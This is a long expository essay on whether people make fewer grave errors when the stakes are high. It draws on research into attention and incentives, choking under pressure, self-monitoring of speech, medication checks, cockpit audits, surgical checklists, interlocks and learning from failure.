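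Psychologists call the exchange of time for accuracy the speed–accuracy trade-off. In their standard model, evidence drifts at random, with a tendency towards the right answer, until it reaches one of two bounds and the person responds. Setting the bounds further apart makes the person slower and more accurate. Someone with a 10% error rate can reduce it to 1% by taking 2.6 times as long on average, and to 0.1% by taking 3.9 times as long. Each tenfold reduction adds a similar amount of time, so if greater accuracy requires only more time, the control cost is roughly logarithmic in the error rate, and the error rate should fall in inverse proportion to the loss from an error. This requires useful evidence to keep arriving, so staring longer at a blurred scan can improve accuracy only up to a point.

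How long a person should look for evidence also depends on what he already believes. Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, model someone who can look for proof of either answer but loses something by waiting. If he is almost certain, he should act at once. If he is fairly sure, he should look for proof that he is wrong and, if none turns up after a while, act on his original opinion, which will sometimes be mistaken. Only someone who starts out quite unsure and can look with little effort should continue until he has proof. The doubter is therefore slower but more accurate than the believer, even with the same amount at stake. Confidence in a wrong plan also makes mistakes hard to notice, so the people who most need to look longer may have the least reason to do so.

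In 2013 the neuroscientists Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the brain weighs effort against its likely benefit in a similar way. They located the calculation in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. It assigns a value to each way a person could direct his attention:

**Expected value of control = sum over outcomes of [P(outcome | control, situation) × value of outcome] − cost of control**

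Control here means both what a person attends to, such as the dose on a label instead of the drug's name, and how hard he attends to it. The theory predicts he will choose the combination with the highest value. He can guard against a particular error, unlike Van Damme and Weibull's player, who could choose only how often he slipped.

The stakes determine how much the outcome is worth, but they affect the benefit of control only if control changes the probability of success. Suppose that concentrating raises a person's chance of success from 90% to 99%. Concentrating then gains them 0.9 units on average if success is worth 10 units, and 90 units if it is worth 1,000. If their chance of success is 10% whatever they do, concentrating gains them nothing at any stakes.

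### Whether people look harder when accuracy pays more

In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, students saw either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could have answered correctly every time, and a very small number did. The others evidently thought the extra points weren't worth the effort of counting.

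If students choose how much attention to give, their accuracy should never fall as the reward rises. Dean and Neligh found no significant departure from this prediction, or from the requirement that people make good use of what they see, for 81% of the students. They also found strong evidence against a fixed capacity for information, which would have kept the students from learning more when the reward rose.

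Most students' accuracy improved less with higher rewards than the logit rule predicts. Under that rule, a student who is right 70% of the time for 40 points should be right about 82% of the time for 70 points and 88% for 95. Dean and Neligh (2023) say in the published version that attention responds to incentives, though not at the rate implied by the standard cost of information. If the same holds for graver errors, the error rate falls as the stakes rise, but not exponentially. However, the rewards were tiny. Dean and Neligh paid for one question in 200, so a right answer was worth between 1 and 19 cents on average.

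Dean and Neligh also found a way to tell extra care from constant noise without measuring effort directly. In one version of their experiment, students could take a safe 50 points or an alternative that gave 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 55 if there were 51. Counting the balls for a possible gain of 5 points was hardly worth the trouble. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which gave 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made counting worthwhile, and students who found 51 red balls had a good reason to pick the alternative worth 55. If a person is equally noisy at all times, a new option can only draw choices away from the old ones. But students chose an old option more often after the new one appeared, so they must have been looking harder.

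People may misjudge how much attention to give a task. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people would pay for help that made a task less demanding. They paid more when accuracy brought higher rewards, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had understood their own attention, and experience did not always correct this. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare what players gain by thinking longer about one move with what they lose by having less time for later ones. Strong players balanced the two, while weaker players spent too long on individual moves. Time pressure also moved players away from the best balance, so people may allocate attention worst when they have the least to spare.

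### When effort improves accuracy

Taking more care does not always reduce errors. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared no pay, low pay and high pay for good performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. Where performance did change, the difference usually came from paying people something instead of nothing, and raising the payment further had less effect.

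The effect of pay depended heavily on the task. All three studies of clerical work in their table found an improvement. Of seven studies of memory, three found an improvement, three found no effect and one found that people did worse when paid. In a 1969 experiment they describe, people learned pairs of digits and nouns and earned either one cent or five for each noun they recalled. Their pupils dilated more for the five-cent nouns, a sign of effort, and they recalled 55% of those against 18% of the one-cent nouns. A year earlier, two of the same researchers and a colleague had people repeat strings of four digits, in some trials adding one to each digit. People's pupils again dilated more for higher pay, but their answers were already right 88% of the time for low pay and did not improve. The extra effort helped when people had room to improve and knew how.

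Average performance can also hide changes in the worst errors. Camerer and Hogarth found that pay often made answers less variable, even where the average stayed the same, probably because bored or careless people stopped giving wild ones. When people predicted bonds' credit ratings, for example, a prize for the best predictors cut the variance in the number of correct ratings from 3.57 to 1.74. If the wildest answers are also the most harmful, higher stakes could reduce grave errors without improving the typical answer. But the variance measures how far people's scores differ, not how much harm their errors cause. In a similar test where people had a scoring formula to help them, the prize raised the variance from 1.85 to 3.35. They also did slightly worse, perhaps because the prize encouraged them to overrule the formula.

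These studies mostly used small payments, but Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, offered some participants more than a month's income. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, gave each two unpaid questions, and then offered a bonus for two questions of a different kind. The bonus was either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings, chosen at random for each session. The median student earned 12,000 shillings a month.

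The students answered questions that people often get wrong. One asked for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The answer is 5, though 10 is tempting. In the Wason selection task, students saw four cards with a number on one side and a colour on the other, and chose which to turn over to test whether every even number had green on the back. They did the task again with drinkers' ages in a bar. Another question asked how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive scan, given that the disease was rare, with the figures shown either as probabilities or as numbers of women. Enke and colleagues also tested whether an irrelevant number pulled the students' estimates towards it, a bias known as anchoring.

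| Task (Enke and colleagues) | Extra time at 100 times the pay | Right answers, standard pay | Right answers, high pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Rare disease or event, in probabilities | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Rare disease or event, in numbers of people or cases | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Card task, numbers and colours | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Card task, drinkers' ages | 28% | 59% | 62% |

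(Accuracy figures are rounded.)

The students tried harder, but only the improvement on bat-and-ball-type puzzles was statistically significant. For the two most abstract tasks, the data rule out improvements of more than about four percentage points. In the anchoring task, students took 24% longer, but the irrelevant number influenced them as much as before. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and graduate-level students for forecasts, and these forecasters expected the high bonus to improve performance by about a quarter.

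The bonus may have helped on only one task because students could check their answers there. A student who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can add up the prices and get 120. The card task has no such check, and a student who misunderstands what would disprove the rule can reread his answer several times without noticing the mistake. Across the experiment, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more right answers. This is a correlation, and students may have taken longer on questions they found hard, but it is consistent with the randomised comparison between bonuses. Students offered the high bonus were hardly more confident in their answers than the others, so some may have realised that the extra time was not helping.

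The students in Nairobi stood to win money, whereas a person facing a grave error usually stands to lose something. Camerer and Hogarth point out that university ethics committees rarely let experimenters impose losses, so the studies they reviewed can't show whether a threatened loss makes people concentrate more than a bonus does. Experiments are also short. Somebody who expects high stakes for years can take courses, practise and ask for advice, which a participant can't do in an hour.

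### When higher stakes make people worse

In some tasks people do worse because they try harder. Camerer and Hogarth describe a puzzle, set by the psychologist Sam Glucksberg in 1962, in which the answer depends on an unusual use of a familiar object. With a visual clue, people offered a prize for speed solved it in 3.7 minutes, compared with 5.0 for unpaid people. Without the clue, fewer of those offered the prize solved it, and they took longer than unpaid people, 11.1 minutes compared with 7.4. They had presumably worked harder at the obvious but wrong approach.

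Practised skills can also break down when the stakes are high, which psychologists call choking under pressure. Professional basketball players sink fewer free throws in playoff games than during the regular season, according to a study that Camerer and Hogarth cite. Tiredness might explain this, but tougher opposition is not an obvious explanation because no opponent interferes with a free throw. One explanation for choking is that anxiety makes people attend to movements they normally make automatically.

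Dan Ariely, Uri Gneezy, George Loewenstein and Nina Mazar tested how very large payments affect performance in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009). They had people in rural India play six games that required memory, creativity or motor skill, such as throwing darts, repeating sequences and fitting pieces into a frame. People who could win close to a month's spending on a single game did worse than those playing for small or moderate prizes, and those two groups did about equally well. In a second experiment, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pressed keys faster when offered a large bonus but got worse at adding numbers. Key pressing may have improved because it requires little except effort.

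Gneezy also worked on the Nairobi study, where bonuses of a similar size relative to income did not significantly worsen performance on any task. The Nairobi students could take their time over a written question, while a dart player gets one throw. Large stakes may therefore harm performance most when people have to act immediately, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to establish this.

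Emergencies often combine high stakes with little time. Specialists in human reliability allow for this by raising the error rate they assume. A standard method is SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and published in 2005. Its starting error rates are 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight working conditions, including the following.

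| Condition (SPAR-H, diagnosis) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| High stress | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 |
| Barely adequate time | 10 |
| Extra time | 0.1 |
| Highly complex task | 5 |
| Little training or experience | 10 |
| Much training or experience | 0.5 |

An operator who has to diagnose a fault under extreme stress and in barely enough time has an assumed error rate of 1% × 5 × 10, or 50%. If the fault is also highly complex, simple multiplication would give the impossible figure of 250%. SPAR-H therefore uses a correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable. With a starting rate *r* and a combined multiplier *m*, it is

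**adjusted error rate = r·m ÷ [r·(m − 1) + 1]**

Here *r* = 0.01 and *m* = 250, so the adjusted rate is about 72%.

None of the eight factors lowers the error rate because the consequences are grave. The manual lists a task that could endanger the plant as an example of high stress, so an analyst may double the rate because of the stakes alone. The control-cost model predicts the opposite. But the multipliers were not measured on operators in real emergencies. Xiao and colleagues point out that human reliability assessment still lacks good data and relies partly on expert judgement. Safety analysts may also have a reason to overestimate errors, following the smoke-detector principle, since adding an unnecessary safeguard is better than leaving out a necessary one.

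### Which errors respond to the stakes

Higher stakes are most likely to reduce an error when inattention causes it and the person knows what they could lose and has the time and skill to do better. A nurse copying a dose from a chart meets these conditions if she knows the drug is dangerous. She can reread the number, which will catch most copying errors. A junior doctor who gets the dose wrong for a patient with kidney disease is more like a student facing the card task. Higher stakes will help only if they make him ask a colleague or look the drug up.

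When people can err in two opposite ways, they can make the worse error less often even if they can't become more accurate. A doctor who can't get any better at telling two diseases apart can still order a test whenever one of them would be fatal. An operator choosing between two valves can't do this if both possible mistakes would be equally disastrous, so he depends on his skill and the time he has.

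When the stakes are high, much of what helps people avoid errors has to be done before the emergency. In SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error rates, extensive training halves the assumed error rate for a diagnosis and extra time cuts it to a tenth. Some reactor designers rely on automatic systems for the first half hour of an accident so that operators have time to work out what has happened before they act.

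## Catching errors before they do harm: self-monitoring, checks and barriers

Extra care prevents some errors. People notice many of the others after making them, and colleagues and machines stop some of the rest. The invented person in the first section caught nine in ten of his grave errors but only half of his trivial ones. Real people may not catch a larger share of their grave errors. They have good reason to look harder for errors that could kill somebody, but those errors aren't necessarily easier to see.

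### Words people stop themselves from saying

To find out whether people catch more serious slips more often, a researcher needs slips that differ in their consequences but arise in the same way. Michael Motley, Carl Camden and Bernard Baars produced them in the early 1980s by getting people to exchange the first sounds of two words. Participants silently read several pairs beginning with *d* and *b*, such as "duck bill" and "dart board", and then had to say "barn door" aloud on cue. Some said "darn bore" instead. Other pairs, such as "tool kits", become vulgar when the sounds are exchanged. Participants completed fewer of the vulgar exchanges than of the harmless ones.

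Participants may have been less likely to form a vulgar phrase in the first place. Motley, Camden and Baars therefore also measured skin conductance, which increases when people sweat with emotion. It rose more when participants correctly read a pair that could have become vulgar, and these answers also took longer. Nooteboom and Quené (2008) take the skin response as evidence that the taboo words were present in inner speech until the speaker edited them out. That is plausible, but a participant who merely noticed what "tool kits" could turn into might also have sweated and hesitated.

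Later experiments conflict on whether people make fewer taboo slips than neutral ones. Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, gave 32 German students 152 word pairs for each type of slip. The students made roughly 21 taboo slips and 44 neutral ones. Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues (2023), in *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words*, used French pairs with 55 students and counted 21 taboo slips and 16 neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Three crude phrases accounted for 17 of the 21 taboo slips, so the result may depend on the choice of words. But these students also said nothing on 30 taboo trials, compared with only 7 neutral ones. If every silence was a slip stopped in time, they caught 59% of their taboo slips and 30% of their neutral ones. The silences came from only 12 students,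 however, and some may have had other causes, such as surprise or forgetting.

In *How Do Speakers Resist Distraction?* (Dhooge and Hartsuiker, 2011), Dutch speakers named pictures that had a word printed across them. One group had to hurry, and read out the word by mistake on 21% of trials if it was neutral and 9% if it was taboo. A second group, asked to be accurate, never read out the word but took 841 milliseconds to name pictures with a taboo word and 803 with a neutral one. Fewer errors and slower answers fit an inner check that people apply more strictly to embarrassing words. If people had been better at ignoring taboo words, they should have answered faster, and if taboo words had only distracted them, they should have read more of them out. However, the two results come from different groups with different instructions.

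| Experiment | Task | Taboo errors | Neutral errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues | German word pairs | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Thieffry and colleagues | French word pairs | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Dhooge and Hartsuiker | Naming pictures in a hurry | 9% | 21% |

The effect is fairly large where it appears. Assuming people are about to say taboo and neutral words by mistake equally often, they make fewer than half as many taboo errors aloud as neutral ones.

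Brain studies provide limited evidence that people check their speech for taboo words. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues found a stronger negative voltage over the front of the scalp 600 to 800 milliseconds after word pairs that could become taboo, which they interpret as conflict between two speech plans. But they chose this interval after inspecting the recordings, and the difference was significant at only one of six electrodes. They also report that an earlier experiment by Severens and colleagues found a similar brain response but more taboo slips than neutral ones. In *Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production* (Teghipco, Okada and colleagues, 2023), 34 people silently recited tongue twisters in a brain scanner. A region of the left temporal lobe that helps people process words was more active during twisters prone to taboo slips, even on trials where people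 reported no error. Since nobody spoke, the researchers couldn't check these reports. *The neurobiology of taboo language processing* (Hansen, McMahon and de Zubicaray, 2019) found that taboo words slowed picture naming and increased activity in a network including the anterior cingulate cortex. This region is active in many demanding tasks, so its activity can't establish that people were checking their words.

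The inner check also needs time. Nooteboom and Quené, in *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, found that after detecting an error internally, speakers take longer to interrupt themselves than to start saying the wrong word, so in conversation they may already be saying it when they try to stop. Wagner-Altendorf's students saw each pair for over a second, which gave them more time to stop themselves than most speakers have.

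### The brain's response to costlier errors

Brain recordings also show that people register some errors almost immediately. When somebody presses the wrong button in a speed test, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp dips within about a tenth of a second, a response called the error-related negativity (ERN). *On the ERN and the significance of errors* (Hajcak, Moser and colleagues, 2005) reports experiments on whether the dip depends on how much an error matters. In one, the dip was deeper on trials where errors lost participants more money. In another, participants responded to the middle symbol in a row while ignoring its neighbours, and the dip was deeper when they knew that the experimenters were evaluating them.

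Participants' performance did not differ between the two cases, so the deeper dip was not associated with fewer errors. The dip also cannot stop the error that produces it, because it comes after the person has pressed the button. At most, it could help the person correct that error or avoid the next one.

Researchers also dispute what the dip measures. In one of two competing accounts described by Frank, Woroch and Curran, the brain releases less dopamine after an error, and the anterior cingulate cortex learns from the drop. *A Mechanism for Error Detection in Speeded Response Time Tasks* (Holroyd, Yeung and colleagues, 2005) presents a related computer model. Its error monitor assigns a value to each combination of what a person sees and does, and registers an error when the value is negative. Such a monitor could respond more strongly to an error that loses more money.

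The other account attributes the dip to conflict between responses. After a hasty press, people continue to process the symbol and begin to prepare the right response, which conflicts with the wrong one. When more is at stake, they may watch the screen more closely and prepare the right response sooner, increasing the conflict. Hajcak's results fit both accounts. If the brain values each error separately, people could catch grave errors selectively, but if they are only more alert when a lot is at stake, they should also catch more of the trivial errors they make at those moments.

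When a task allows two kinds of error on the same trial, the person is equally alert to both. The dip in brain activity is still deeper for the error that loses more money, which favours separate valuation. However, a similar brain response to feedback is sometimes the same for bad and very bad outcomes and differs only for good ones. The worst outcome in all these experiments is a small loss or mild embarrassment.

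### Prescriptions and the people who check them

Errors in chemotherapy can kill. Ranchon, Salles and colleagues (2011), in *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, tracked 6,607 chemotherapy prescriptions at a French teaching hospital over a year. Doctors wrote the prescriptions by hand, pharmacists checked each one against the patient's details and the planned treatment, and technicians double-checked every step of the preparation. There was at least one error in 341 prescriptions, and staff intercepted 329 of these before the patient received the drug.

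Physicians then judged what the intercepted errors could have done. About 81% would have had no effect on the patient's health, 13.4% would have caused temporary injury, 2.6% would have caused permanent injury, and 2.6% would have threatened the patient's life. In one case, a doctor had prescribed 592.5 mg of vinblastine instead of 9.48 mg. The physicians estimated that the checks had prevented between four and eight deaths.

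Twelve erroneous prescriptions got through and none injured anybody, which is weak evidence that staff caught harmful errors more reliably than harmless ones. If they had caught both equally often, about two of the twelve should have been harmful, and there was roughly a 9% chance that none would be. On the same assumption, there was over a 50% chance that none of the twelve would be among the gravest errors, those that threatened permanent injury or death, so the year's figures provide almost no evidence about those. The evidence about harmful errors in general also depends on comparing what did happen to twelve patients with what physicians thought could have happened to the others.

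More severe errors may also be easier to spot. Several of the prescriptions that could have killed were for exactly ten times the right dose, and a pharmacist who knows the usual dose is more likely to notice a tenfold overdose than a 10% one. That pharmacist would catch more of the grave errors even when checking every prescription with the same care. But 196 of the 449 individual errors were missing entries on the form, such as a date or a signature. These are hard to overlook, though usually harmless, so they raise the catch rate for trivial errors.

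The overall catch rate is also probably overstated. Staff reported only five errors in administering over 22,000 drugs, and Ranchon and colleagues suspect that many administration and pharmacy errors went unreported. If staff missed or did not report another hundred errors, the true share of individual errors intercepted would be 79% instead of 97%.

How often errors were caught depended heavily on where in the process they occurred. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* (Han, Heo and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in 9,046 reports from South Korean pharmacies, of which 88.3% were near misses.

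| Stage of the error | Intercepted in the French hospital | Near misses in Korean pharmacies |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 405 of 408 (99%) | 7,819 of 8,098 (97%) |
| Preparing or dispensing | 30 of 36 (83%) | 109 of 605 (18%) |
| Giving or taking the drug | 1 of 5 (20%) | 30 of 171 (18%) |

In Korea, dispensing accounted for 6.7% of the errors but 73.3% of the harmful ones. A pharmacist checks the dose a doctor writes, but if the pharmacist dispenses the wrong tablets, usually only the patient is left to notice, and the patient may not know what the tablets should look like. So a pharmacist's error can do more harm than a doctor's even if both take equal care and the wrong dose is the same.

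The Korean figures exaggerate this difference, however. Han and colleagues combined reports of safety incidents with insurance claims against pharmacists. Claims mostly arise when a pharmacist's own error has reached a patient, and are unlikely when the patient spotted the error at the counter. The 18% for dispensing therefore can't be used as a catch rate. The French hospital's data included no such claims, and the last stage still had the lowest figure, though it was based on only five errors.

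### Errors on ordinary flights

Airlines can record errors without relying on anyone to report them. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit during an ordinary flight and notes the crew's errors and how the crew responds. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect summarised several thousand such flights in *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (2006). Observers saw at least one error on about 80% of flights, with an average of about three per flight. Crews mismanaged about a quarter of the errors, meaning that the error led to another one or put the aircraft in an "undesired state", such as flying at the wrong altitude or approaching too fast.

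Crews make three errors per flight and mismanage a quarter of them, which comes to about three mismanaged errors every four flights. Yet far fewer than one airline flight in a million ends in a fatal accident. Nearly all the difference comes from what happens after an error is mismanaged. If an aircraft is at the wrong altitude, for example, the crew may correct it, a controller or a warning system may alert them, or no other aircraft may be nearby.

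Robert Helmreich's earlier analysis of cockpit audits, published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000, shows how much the type of error matters.

| Type of error (Helmreich, 2000) | Share of all errors | Share that led to an undesired state |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate breach of procedure | 54% | 2% |
| Right procedure carried out wrongly | 29% | 23% |
| Misunderstanding or poor communication | 6% | 11% |
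| Poor decision | 6% | 43% |
| Lack of skill or knowledge | 5% | 69% |

Errors from lack of skill or knowledge were rare, but most of them had consequences, and so did many poor decisions. This fits Reason's view that people find mistakes much harder to notice than slips. The pattern doesn't prove his view, since a wrong decision about the weather may be more dangerous than a skipped checklist item however quickly the crew notices it, and pilots may breach procedures mostly when they judge it safe. Crews may also fly more carefully than usual because they know somebody is watching.

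### Checklists and second checkers

A checklist makes people look for particular errors while they can still correct them. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist, for example, has 19 items. Before the first cut, the team confirms the patient's name, the operation, the site and whether the patient has had antibiotics. Before the patient leaves the operating theatre, a nurse confirms that no sponge or instrument has been left inside the body. Most of these steps take a few seconds, and leaving one out can be disastrous.

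Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues introduced the surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and reported the results in 2009. Deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. The researchers compared patients before and after the change without randomising anyone, though people often call the study a trial. The hospitals had also trained their staff, who knew that researchers were watching.

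David Urbach and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2014, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario. The death rate within 30 days was 0.71% in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and 0.65% in the three months after. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The adjusted odds of death fell by 9%, with a confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That interval is consistent with a useful benefit, but not with anything like the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

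The Ontario patients had a lower risk to begin with, and the government had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. The hospitals claimed almost perfect compliance, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon isn't listening. When Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time in random order, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. A checklist probably works when teams stop and use it, but Urbach and colleagues measured the effect of hospitals adopting one, which doesn't guarantee that teams use it that way.

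A second checker is meant to catch what the first missed. If each misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. But suppose half of each person's misses come from a misleading label that fools anybody who reads it. Then both miss 5% of errors because of the label and about 0.3% by coincidence, so the second checker reduces the misses from 10% to only 5.3%, despite being just as careful as before. This is true however severe the error is, so both will miss even a lethal dose if the label hides it.

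In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing what the first one found. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 5,140 doses at a children's hospital and reported in 2021 that policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses checked independently in about 1% of these cases. In most of the others, the first nurse gave the second some of the answers. The required double checks were not associated with fewer or less serious errors than single checks. When nurses double-checked without having to, errors were fewer and less serious. Perhaps they asked for help when they were in doubt, or perhaps the nurses who chose to double-check were more careful in other ways.

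### Interlocks and failure targets

An interlock prevents a dangerous action whether or not anybody notices the error. A microwave oven stops when the cook opens the door, and most automatic cars won't shift out of park unless the driver has a foot on the brake. In the French hospital, somebody nearly injected vincristine, a cancer drug meant for a vein, into the fluid around a patient's spinal cord, where it is usually fatal. Ward staff caught the error just in time. Many hospitals now supply the drug in a small infusion bag instead of a syringe, which makes injecting it around the spinal cord nearly impossible.

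The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows why operators who catch their own errors may still need an interlock to protect patients. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated its accidents in 1993. At a Texas clinic in 1986, an operator typed *x* for X-rays instead of *e* for an electron beam, noticed the slip and corrected it within seconds. The machine's software could not handle such a fast correction, and the patient received a massive overdose. An older model, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault. At the University of Chicago, students typing in unusual sequences blew its fuses, but its separate protective circuits kept the beam off. The designers had left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, so such an error could kill a patient.

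Aircraft designers provide more of this protection where a failure would be more severe. Under the American and European rules for large airliners, a manufacturer must consider the effects of each possible system failure and show that the failure is rare enough given those effects.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly less safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
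| Major | Much less safety margin, discomfort and perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators used a rough calculation to limit each catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to one in a billion flight hours. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them. They also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure.

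Each class has to be a hundred times rarer than the one before. If each is also a hundred times as harmful, the expected harm is the same at every level, as it nearly is for a person with a logarithmic control cost. Unlike a pilot, who can't duplicate his own senses, engineers can deliberately aim for this pattern by adding a second pump or a third computer to the systems whose failure would be worst.

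The limits apply to equipment, and regulators don't ask manufacturers to calculate the probability of a pilot's error. Manufacturers still have to assume how pilots will respond to a failure, and Boeing's assumption about the 737 MAX contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing classed an unwanted activation of a flight-control system called MCAS as "major" in normal flight, expecting the crew to recognise and counter it promptly. Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

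### Careful people or careful design

Judging people by the harm they cause gives them credit for much that belongs to the system around them. In the French hospital, staff made an error that could have caused permanent injury or threatened life in roughly one prescription in 390. No patient was injured, so someone who looked only at the patients would conclude that staff never made such errors. Much of the credit for preventing harm belongs to the pharmacists, but they were working within a system the hospital had set up, in which they checked every prescription whether or not anyone thought it dangerous.

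This objection is strong but incomplete. People who think about severity design the checks and interlocks, and often add them after an accident. Using a checklist or asking a colleague to look at a dose is also a way of exercising care. The objection applies mainly to the claim that a person working alone becomes far more reliable when the stakes are high.

To test that claim, researchers have to count errors before anybody else catches them, as cockpit observers and the French pharmacists did, and sort them by the harm they could have caused. They can also compare the same task with and without a barrier, preferably in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. If harm rises sharply without the barrier but the number of errors stays the same, the barrier was preventing the harm. People may take less care when a barrier protects them, so somebody who has just lost one might do badly at first and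 then become more careful. The test therefore has to last long enough for people to adjust.

Planting errors could show whether severity itself makes people more likely to catch an error. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to measure how many the screeners find. A hospital could similarly add fake prescriptions to the pharmacists' queue and withdraw them before anyone prepared the drugs. Each would contain a tenfold overdose, which would be fatal for some of the drugs and nearly harmless for others. If the errors were equally easy to notice and pharmacists caught more of the fatal ones, the likely reason would be their attention to the consequences.

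## Learning from serious consequences, and the problem of rare ones

Pharmacists who check more carefully for tenfold overdoses must have learned that these can kill, but very few learned it by causing a death themselves. People usually learn quickly from a serious consequence they suffer. But most people never suffer one, and after years without an accident they may conclude that what they do is safe.

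### Learning from one bad outcome

Some animals learn to avoid a danger after meeting it once. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that triggered a light and a clicking noise when they drank. They made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but ignored the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite. Later experiments showed that a single illness is enough to make a rat avoid a flavour, even if the illness begins hours after the rat drinks.

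People learn this way too. In a study published in 1978, Ilene Bernstein gave children an unfamiliar flavour of ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that caused nausea. Weeks later, only about 20% of them wanted it again, compared with about 70% of children who had eaten it without such treatment. The children had quickly learned to avoid ice cream that hadn't made them ill. The rats' behaviour also suggests that this kind of learning works only for certain pairs of signal and harm. A nurse whose patient dies an hour after an injection won't automatically connect the death with the label on the vial. She has to work out what went wrong, or somebody has to tell her.

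In 2001 Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then showed them the right answers. On a later test, people were more likely to correct errors they had made confidently than wrong guesses. This "hypercorrection effect" is surprising because firm beliefs ought to be harder to change. It seems to occur partly because people pay more attention to feedback that surprises them. When Butterfield and Metcalfe played faint tones during the feedback in a later experiment, people missed more of them when learning that a confident answer was wrong. People may also know more about the subjects they answer confidently, which would make the right answers easier to remember.

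This is encouraging for mistakes, the errors in which a person confidently follows a wrong plan. However, the effect depends on someone showing the person the right answer. Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh found in 2011 that the effect persisted after a week, but that people who had forgotten the right answer by then tended to return to their confident error. A confident error also isn't necessarily a serious one. Keith, Horvath and Klamar (2020) studied severity directly in *The more severe the merrier* and concluded that people learn more from errors at work when the consequences are worse.

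### What organisations learn and forget

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compares what organisations learn from failure and from success in space launches, where a serious failure is hard to overlook. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail on later launches than those that had never failed, while organisations learned little from successes. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year organisations still had 89% of the knowledge they gained from failures, but only 34% of what they gained from successes.

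The statistical method may exaggerate this difference. Studies of this kind usually predict the next result from the numbers of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested this method on simulated data in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1% chance of failure and nobody learned anything. The method still often indicated that past failures significantly reduced the chance of another.

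The false result comes from how the method counts past failures and successes. Among attempts made after exactly two failures, only the last one fails, because that failure raises the count to three. The last attempt also follows more successes than any other attempt in the group. Among attempts with the same number of past failures, past successes therefore appear to make failure more likely. Because the true chance of failure never changes, the calculation must offset this apparent effect by making past failures appear protective.

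The researchers list Madsen and Desai's study among those that use this method. They did not rerun its analysis, and its additional controls may reduce the problem, but the launch data are weaker evidence than the precise percentages make them seem. The researchers also used a different method on liver transplants, looking at the few operations after each failure. They found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failing, and by some measures another failure was more likely. The same tired team or faulty procedure could have caused both failures, so this doesn't mean that surgeons learn nothing.

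Organisations can also forget what they have learned. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that serious errors push companies towards safety and away from efficiency and innovation, and that companies later drift back. They studied 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* explains that after a serious drug error, a company ran more extensive clinical trials and published more about the results. Then the press lost interest, new products and lower costs seemed more urgent, and the company took the absence of further errors, which its precautions had helped bring about, as a reason to relax.

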